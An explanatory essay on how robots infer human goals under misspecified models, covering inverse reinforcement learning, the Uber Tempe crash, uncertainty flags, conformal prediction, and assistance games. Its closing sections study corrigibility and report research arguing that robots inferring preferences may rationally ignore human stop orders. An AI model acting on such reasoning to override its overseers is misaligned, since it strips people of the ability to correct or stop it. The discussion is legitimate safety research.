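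Designers sometimes rely on a weaker condition, called a "grain of truth," which only requires the prior to give the truth a nonzero probability. Simchowitz and colleagues explain that this is enough when the agent has a very long time to learn, but guarantees little in short tasks. Their example is a news site that gets only a few chances to recommend an article before the reader leaves. The bench robot also has little time to learn, since it sees only about three hand movements.

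The average loss can also be small when a few people lose a lot. If one person in ten wants C, the robot with no "something else" hypothesis gets an average return of 2.365 across everyone it serves, and the robot with the right prior of 0.10 gets 2.509. The difference is only 0.14 per person because the robot with the right prior also brings most of the people who want C a wrong part, at an average return of −21.

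*EUBRL* (2025) gives an example with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. The prior gives some probability to every payout rate, so nothing is missing from the hypothesis space. Even so, the paper shows that under certain priors the agent will very probably stick with one lever, because these priors discourage it from collecting the evidence that would correct them.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends a bound on lost return when learning from recordings to models that cannot represent the real environment. It measures the error of the best available model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real environment, averaged over the situations in the recordings. This measure is sensible if the recordings resemble the job. If a designer records only volunteers who were told to fetch part A or part B, the divergence can be zero, and a person who wants part C will still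 get the wrong part.

### Small errors in the human model

Robots that learn feature weights instead of choosing from a list of goals often use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions. This method also needs a human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no such model will ever be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow settings, because fully explaining how people's wants turn into actions would answer many of the main questions of psychology. For example, people tend to discount the future hyperbolically, while most human models use a constant discount factor γ. This raises the question of how much a slightly wrong model matters.

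Skalse and Abate turned this into a formal test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A human model f is robust to the true behaviour g if every reward inferred from g using f is equivalent to the person's real reward. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. The test assumes unlimited data, so more demonstrations can't fix a model that fails it.

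The Boltzmann model is robust to errors in β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for a closely related model, where a person who is more random than the learner assumes looks exactly like a person with weaker preferences. If the true β is 1.39 and the learner assumes 3, it infers the preferences at 46% of their true strength but in the right order.

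At the bench, however, a wrong β matters because it makes the robot too sure or too hesitant after the few movements it sees. The strength of a preference also matters if the robot has to weigh it against something in fixed units, such as the time lost by taking a longer path around the person.

Other errors can be much worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. They proved that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, or if the learner's transition model is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the learned reward will be at a distance below 0.5 from the person's. They call two rewards at that distance nearly orthogonal.

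Very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state, doesn't change which policy is best, because the bonus for entering a state is subtracted on leaving it. But the two cancel only if the discount factor γ is correct. If the person discounts by 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.90, a Φ of 1,000 leaves 10 uncancelled, as much as the bench robot receives for a correct delivery. The person's behaviour doesn't limit the size of Φ, so the remainder can be arbitrarily large.

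Skalse and Abate suggest that a designer might avoid this by allowing only a restricted set of rewards. A short list of goals is already such a restriction, because it doesn't allow an arbitrary Φ. But the restricted set has to contain the true reward, and with part C it doesn't.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also prove a bad worst case, in which a tiny change to the human model produces an enormous error in the inferred reward. But their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. For better-behaved people they prove that

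expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks as θ varies. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes it more attractive. Under this condition, every improvement in the human model tightens the bound on the reward error.

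They tested the idea in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer θ, the position of the pad, from how people flew. Ten people played, and many of their flights crashed because they didn't properly account for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, treated it as the true human, and gave the learner a series of human models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The error in the inferred pad position shrank as the model got closer to the imitation, with no sudden failures.

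Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also criticise Hong and colleagues' error measure, because two sets of reward parameters can be close together and still produce opposite rankings of all policies. These criticisms of the general theory are fair, but they have less force in Lunar Lander, where θ is a position on the ground and a small error means landing slightly off the pad.

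So the two results are compatible. One shows what can go wrong when the set of possible rewards is very large, and the other shows that better human models help when θ is a simple quantity and people behave smoothly. In all of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner could represent the true θ, so the experiments don't show what happens when it can't.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how simulated people were irrational with learners that always assumed the Boltzmann model. Assuming the wrong model hurt learning far more than any difference between the types of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a distant one is more than four steps away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is at least almost as good as the distant one. A robot at the bench could make the same error when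 someone picks up the closest tool because they haven't noticed the right one.

### What the Tempe car assumed about pedestrians

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. Its software predicted people's movements from a list of possible goals, although it was not a Bayesian reinforcement learner and the crash does not test one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the goals on the list.

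The software classified each object it detected, gave it a goal typical of its class, and then predicted its path from that goal and the object's past positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along the lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either. The software could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

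| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
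| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but until the last 1.2 seconds none of these predictions put her on a collision course that the car could not steer around. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. A Bayes filter might have helped by keeping her earlier positions as evidence. But if its only hypotheses had been "stationary" and "travelling along the lane", it would have divided all its belief between those two, as the bench robot does with A and B.

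When the software did recognise the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. By then, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limit, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

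The missing goal was one of many faults behind the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators, the state's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

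Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators' training included practice with such pedestrians. The company knew that people crossed this way, but its software did not include it among a pedestrian's possible goals, and driving the route more often did not add it.

After the crash, Uber made crossing mid-block a possible goal for pedestrians, kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation can't show how much the new goal contributed.

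Volvo, which built the car, separately simulated its standard emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and in it the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The system brakes for a pedestrian on a collision course without needing to work out where the person wants to go.

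## Detecting that no hypothesis fits

The Bayes filter only compares values of θ with one another. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which hides any sign that all of the hypotheses fit badly. Suppose the hand at the bench has moved three times toward A and three times toward B. A person who wants A would produce that sequence with probability 0.004, and so would a person who wants B. A person moving at random would produce it with probability 0.016, about four times as often. The robot's belief is 0.5 for each part whether the person wants one of them or is moving at random.

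*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats which hypothesis is right and whether any of them is right as separate questions, and presents a method that lets a robot arm check both when a person pushes it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to people who guide the arm through a whole task.

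### Treating β as a second unknown

Designers usually fix the Boltzmann model's β in advance, but here the robot infers it. It keeps a joint belief over θ and β, and updates both after each human input u:

b′(θ, β) = P(u | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ_θ′,β′ P(u | θ′, β′) b(θ′, β′)

If the input is a good choice for some θ, that θ gains probability together with a high β. If the input is a poor choice for every θ, low values of β predict it best, because a low β assigns more probability to poor choices. The robot flags that no hypothesis fits when the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every θ.

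At the bench, let β be either 0 (random movement) or 1.39 (the usual 80%), with equal prior probabilities. The robot raises the flag if, for each of the two parts, β = 0 predicts the movements better than β = 1.39.

| Movements seen | Wants A, β = 1.39 | Wants B, β = 1.39 | Either part, β = 0 | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two toward A | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 | No |
| One each way | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 | Yes |
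| Three each way | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Eight toward A, two toward B | 0.0067 | Below 0.00001 | 0.0010 | No |

In this small problem, β = 0 makes the same predictions as the "something else" hypothesis did earlier. The flag goes up sooner because random movement now has a prior probability of 0.5 instead of 0.10.

The flag is unreliable after only two movements. A person who wants A moves once each way 32% of the time, which raises a false alarm. A person who wants part C, midway between A and B, moves twice in the same direction half the time, which doesn't raise the flag. If the robot asked whenever the flag went up, it would therefore bring the wrong part to half of these people instead of all of them. If C lies just behind A, β doesn't help, because the person moves as if they wanted A.

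### Demonstrations with a cup of coffee

The 2020 experiments used a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. θ was a vector of weights on three features: speed, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The human model was the Boltzmann model applied to whole paths, so a path ξ was more likely the lower its value of θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) holds the path's total for each feature. The researchers considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and used 1,500 sample paths to represent all possible paths. Because β multiplies the weights, they scaled every weight vector to the same length to make β comparable across hypotheses.

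Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from the laptop. Distance from the laptop was one of the robot's features. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights, and the other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot pooled all 12, it still found the right weights, but the most probable β fell to about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration.

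The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Its belief spread almost evenly over all 19 sets of weights and concentrated at the lowest values of β, both for a typical single demonstration and for all 12 together. The robot had therefore detected that none of its hypotheses explained what people were doing.

### Cases that mislead the robot

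Bobu and colleagues also looked for situations where the measure fails. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but they were in a different place. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a direct path that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. Pooling all 12 paths lowered its confidence in the laptop explanation but didn't eliminate it.

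This is another form of the part-behind-A problem. A wrong hypothesis that predicts the right behaviour gets a high β, and the robot has no reason to doubt it until the wrong and correct hypotheses call for different movements. A person working next to the robot might provide such a case only after the robot has made a mistake.

In another test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature already in the robot's model. The robot measured this as the sum of the distances from the table along the path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because it felt more natural. Their demonstrations were therefore noisy under the robot's model, and a single one often left several sets of weights plausible. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot found the correct weights with fairly high confidence.

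In the table case, β was low even though the feature was on the list, because the robot's definition of it differed from what people had in mind. A low β therefore does not always mean that a feature is missing. The researchers say that their method cannot distinguish a gap in the hypothesis space from an error in the human model. The method also becomes weaker as the hypothesis space grows, because a large enough set of hypotheses will include one that explains almost any single input. Only varied evidence from the same person can then rule out the wrong explanations.

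A poor fit can also occur because the person changed their mind. Suppose the hand moves toward A five times and then toward B five times. A robot that assumes a fixed θ calculates that random movement is about nine times as likely to produce this sequence as a steady wish for either part, so it flags that no hypothesis fits. But a person who switched from A to B halfway would be more than 100 times as likely to produce the sequence as random movement would. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues instead treats every poor fit as a change of goal. A robot that considers only one of these explanations will apply it even when the other is correct.

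### How hard the person pushed

A joint belief over θ and β takes too long to compute while someone is pushing on a moving arm, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β for pushes from effort alone. A person who wants the cup lower can show it most easily by pushing straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, they probably meant something else.

The method has five steps:

1. Measure the push u, which is a list of k joint torques.
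2. Work out how the push would bend the rest of the planned path, and how much each known feature would change.
3. Find u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values.
4. Compute β from the difference in effort between u and u*.
5. Convert β into a probability that the push was about a known feature, and scale the learning accordingly.

The formula for the fourth step is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

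Here λ sets how much people mind effort, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques. The formula gives the value of β that makes the observed push most probable. Up to a constant, the log probability is (k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives β̂.

As a simplified example, suppose a push has only a downward and a sideways part, so k = 2, and let λ = 1. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared effort of 25. A push of 3 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much with a squared effort of 9, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)) ≈ 0.06. If the person had pushed 3 down and only 0.5 sideways, β̂ would be 4.

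To find which values of β̂ count as low, the researchers had 12 people each push the arm once to correct its height above the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot's model included only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature also noticeably changed the features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from these.

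These recordings give the robot two distributions of β̂, one for pushes it can explain and one for pushes it can't. With E = 1 for "explained" and E = 0 for "not explained", Bayes' rule turns a new β̂ into P(E | β̂), and the robot updates its weights by

θ′ = θ − α × [Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)] × (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

where Γ_i = P(E = i | β̂) × P(Φ(pushed path) | θ′, E = i), and α is the learning rate. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the robot understood the push, given both the effort and the resulting feature values. It depends on the new weights θ′, so the program solves the equation numerically.

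The robot multiplies the ordinary update for learning from pushes by its estimated probability that it understood the push, so a probability of 1 gives the ordinary update. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and a push reduces the total distance from the table by 2. The ordinary update raises the weight on that distance by 0.2. If the robot estimates only a one in ten chance that it understood the push, it raises the weight by 0.02.

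### What people noticed

Bobu and colleagues tested the rule with 12 people who had never used the robot, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and people pushed the arm to correct the fault. The robot had the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. Each person worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that kept β fixed and so learned fully from every push.

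| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower when β is estimated (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the weights while learning | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Smaller when β is estimated (p = 0.0025) |

Regret here is the gap between the feature values of the path the person was told to teach and those of the path the robot took. In the questionnaire, people reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046). Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.35) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

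Those answers make sense, because ignoring a push about the angle of the cup does not teach the robot about angles. Estimating β kept one misunderstanding from spoiling the rest of the robot's behaviour, but it did not resolve the original complaint. The study's conditions also favoured the measure, because the researchers told people which fault to correct and showed them the desired path, and the calibration pushes had involved the same kinds of correction. With 12 people, the study could have missed a small loss on the pushes the robot did understand.

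### Adding the missing feature

A robot that detects a gap in its hypotheses can ask a person to help fill it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that infers a β below the threshold stops learning from the push and asks for feature traces instead. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. If the missing feature is closeness to a laptop, they might start with the gripper directly above the laptop and move it outward until they are comfortable with the distance.

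A trace contains much more information than a single push. The feature's value should fall from the start of the trace to the end, so each pair of positions is a training example in which the earlier position has the higher value. A trace with 20 positions gives 190 such pairs. A small neural network learns from these comparisons to assign every position a value between 0 and 1. Extra training examples encourage it to give all traces the same starting value and the same ending value. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push it had not understood to set the weight.

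The researchers taught a real arm six features this way, including distance from a laptop and a rule for keeping away from a person, with more space in front than at the side. Compared with learning a reward from complete demonstrations, the method needed less human input and produced rewards that worked better in new positions. But the network had trouble when given both the positions and the rotation of the gripper, because some of these happened to vary together in the traces. The researchers trained it on positions alone or rotation alone, so someone has to know in advance which kind of feature is missing.

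*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method to a setting where the person teaches each feature separately before showing how to combine them.

Traces can be ambiguous in the same way as demonstrations. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest moving the object instead of the arm. The robot's path stays the same and the person slides the laptop away until the path is acceptable, so only the laptop's position changes.

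In their test with a cup next to a laptop, none of the models could identify from arm movements which object mattered. After traces in which the laptop moved, a model that received each object's position relative to the gripper learned a feature close to the correct one. The original trace method did not, and two other models marked too wide an area to be avoided. The researchers made all the traces themselves in small virtual scenes, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would choose to move the right object. Such traces may also be hard to collect in a workshop, where the object that matters may be bolted down or may be the person working with the robot.

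### Features that people forgot to show

Sometimes the feature is on the robot's list but the person didn't convey it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for this by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations, and they give each feature its own β. If a feature's value stays steady, that suggests the person was paying attention to it, while wide variation suggests that they either weren't paying attention to it or didn't care about it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

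In a study with a real arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations under three conditions. A measure of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The changes are small, but the difference between naming the feature and either alternative was clear (p < 0.001). People who watched the robot make a mistake apparently still needed to be told which feature it involved. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the effect of a wrong diagnosis.

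A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with pairs of simulated paths, and the person picks the better path in each pair. The robot keeps its belief about the features that people taught well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and chooses pairs that differ in the neglected features. With 12 new participants, both the revised belief and an explanation of what to look at improved the learned reward. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 among people who moved the arm by hand in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

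If the robot wrongly decides that people neglected a feature when teaching it, it discards good information and has to ask for it again. Both papers also assume that the list contains every feature that matters. A robot using either method can detect that people neglected a laptop, but it can't discover that they care about something missing from the list.

### Calibrated sets of answers

Another approach does not change the human model but measures how often the robot's confidence has been justified before. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that use a large language model to interpret instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then gives a confidence for each option.

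The program calibrates these confidences with conformal prediction. Suppose the designer has 99 past scenarios with known right answers and wants the robot's set of options to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. For each scenario, the program computes 1 minus the confidence that the language model gave to the right answer, then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 results. If that number is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. With confidences of 0.55, 0.35, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, two options remain, so the robot asks the person to choose between them. If only one option remained, the robot would act on it without asking.

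The 90% guarantee holds even if the language model's confidences are poor, but the sets then become larger and the robot asks more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the robot needed 10 to 24% less help than with other methods. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest confidence in each whole sequence, because earlier actions affect later situations.

The guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of assumption is less plausible for sequential decisions. At the bench, the assumption would fail if the designer calibrated only on people who wanted A or B and then put the robot next to someone who wanted C.

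Including people who want C in the calibration does not fully solve this, because the guarantee holds only on average. If one person in ten wants C, a robot that is wrong about all of those people and right about everyone else still reaches 90%. The fifth option helps only if the language model assigns it enough confidence when it is the correct answer.

#### Asking only when the answer matters

The robot doesn't need to ask which intent a person has if all the plausible ones call for the same action. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024), the robot starts with a set of plausible intents and works out the best action for each. In the paper's sorting example, a person might be collecting vegetables, produce, toys or orange things. Vegetables and produce go in the same bin, so the robot doesn't ask which of the two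 the person means. It asks only if the remaining intents call for different bins. This approach reduced human help by 5 to 30% compared with other methods.

If no intent reaches the confidence threshold, the robot's set of intents is empty, so it stops and counts the task as failed. Stopping is sensible, but an empty set is a poor test for a missing intent. The confidences add up to 1, so an empty set means only that no listed intent stands out. The bench robot can be 94% sure of A when the person wants C, in which case its set would contain A.

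*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce smaller sets, so the robot asks less often and the coverage guarantee still holds.

#### When the robot cannot do what the person wants

A robot may understand a request and still be unable to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that predicts the result of each of ten possible movements and puts it into words. A vision-language model compares these descriptions with the instruction and can also choose "none of the above". After calibration, the robot acts if only one movement remains and asks a question if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the controls, and the robot learns from the correction.

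The vision-language model tended to be overconfident when all ten movements did the same thing. If every movement put a block in the right-hand hole, the model favoured that hole even when the instruction was to use the side of the person's dominant hand. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the model first list the possible intents, including that the person might be left-handed, and then judge the movements under each one. This produced better-calibrated sets than asking it to choose directly.

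| Share of steps needing human input | Calibrated robot | Person decides when to step in | Robot asks when its learned policies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

A spoken question counted as one step in these figures. The sets were meant to contain every correct option 85% of the time on test instructions similar to the 80 used for calibration. "None of the above" here means none of the robot's movements fits the instruction. It can reveal a missing skill, but it reveals a missing intent only if the vision-language model generates that intent.

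### What to do after the flag goes up

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task should stop and ask, while one that receives occasional corrections can discard those it can't explain and carry on. It is reasonable to discard a push as evidence about θ, but returning to the old path is riskier because the person may have been pushing the arm away from their body. The robot in the 2018 paper's opening example has no feature for distance from the person. Near a person, the robot should hold back or move away until it knows more, even if it learns nothing from the push.

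It should then ask a question that allows an answer outside its list. "A or B?" gives a person who wants C no proper way to reply. *PACT* (2026) describes a robot with a daily limit on questions that asks "What is your true intent?" when its evidence is contradictory or leaves no reliable intent to act on. An open question is also a good first step because a low β doesn't identify its cause. A person can say in a few words that they want a cloth, have changed their mind or have a stiff shoulder. Feature traces take longer and make sense only once the robot knows that a feature is missing.

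Suppose asking at the bench carries a penalty of 2. If the person wants A or B, the robot brings the right part, and its return from the time it asks is 8. If the person wants C, the robot gets −2 by standing aside, compared with −20 for bringing the wrong part. It also gets −2 if nobody answers and it stands aside.

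## Whether an uncertain robot accepts correction

A robot can ask for help only if it notices that something is wrong. Often the person notices first and tries to stop the arm. Researchers call a machine that accepts such correction corrigible. A planner has no built-in reason to be corrigible, because a stopped arm can't earn the reward for a delivery. But a robot that is unsure what the person wants may have a reason, because the person's attempt to stop it is evidence that it was about to do the wrong thing. This argument comes from work on assistance games, which treat the person as a second decision-maker.

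### The person as a second player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game between a person and a robot that later papers call an assistance game. It has:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive, where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's
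- a prior over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ

Only the person knows θ. Both players know the prior and see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected return.

In a latent MDP, the designer writes the person's behaviour into the transition function before the robot starts planning, whereas in an assistance game the person chooses how to behave, knowing that the robot is learning. At the bench, someone who wants A might exaggerate the reach toward it, and a robot that assumed a likelihood of 0.8 would then learn too little from each movement.

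Teaching can be worthwhile even when it makes the person's own work slightly worse. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, their own items are worth 1, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, without any separate reward for teaching.

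Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that solving a single POMDP gives the best pair of policies, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. But each action in this POMDP has to specify what the person would do for every θ. With four possible actions and ten values of θ, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. The new method could solve larger games, in which the person taught, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the return rose.

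### An assistant for building houses

Most solved assistance games have had about ten values of θ or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ values, set in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from blocks on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, using a plan that only the person can see. The assistant, which is software rather than a physical robot, moves around the same grid and places and breaks blocks. Each correct change earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

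The researchers fixed a human model in advance, which turned the game into a POMDP. The model came from 18 recorded building sessions with five people, and it combined imitation of their actions with a search for rewarding ones. The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, the training algorithm that BRPO uses, but most of its early changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network reads the history and predicts the block at each position in the plan, the person's next action and the future return. It also suggests an action for the assistant. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to choose an action.

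With this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's block changes from 245 to 179. Sixteen real people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7, and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone.

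The assistant learned from corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it broke the others. But a wrong block does no lasting harm, and the study did not test whether the assistant would let a person switch it off. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own changes, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

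### Why uncertainty gives a reason to stop

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a single decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. The argument for waiting has five premises:

1. The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's reward.
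2. The robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.
3. The person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative.
4. Waiting loses nothing.
5. The robot has no other way to learn about U.

Acting at once is worth the average of U. Waiting is worth more than that because the person removes all the negative cases from the average, and more than switching off because the positive cases remain. The person's decision is therefore useful to the robot in the same way as a look at their hand. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, like a power cut, it would have no reason to wait.

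The same calculation applies at the bench. Suppose the robot announces that it will bring A. Bringing A at once is worth 30b − 20, where b is the robot's belief that A is correct. Waiting is worth 10b if the person stops every wrong delivery and no right ones. The last column of the table gives the highest rate of wrong decisions by the person at which waiting is still better than acting at once.

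| Lead for A | b(A) | Bring A at once | Let the person decide | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.941 | 8.24 | 9.41 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.985 | 9.54 | 9.85 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(person overrules the robot)

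Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

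In the researchers' calculations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Its average value was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### When the robot has reason to ignore a stop

Because people make mistakes, the theory favours some disobedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with one that infers θ from the orders and does what seems best. If the person is not perfectly rational and the robot's model is correct, the inferring robot earns more reward on average. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are actually best.

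The result changes if the robot's model lacks a feature the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found in simulation that such a robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model has extra, irrelevant features is more obedient and still outperforms a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain each one individually. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying after the trial.

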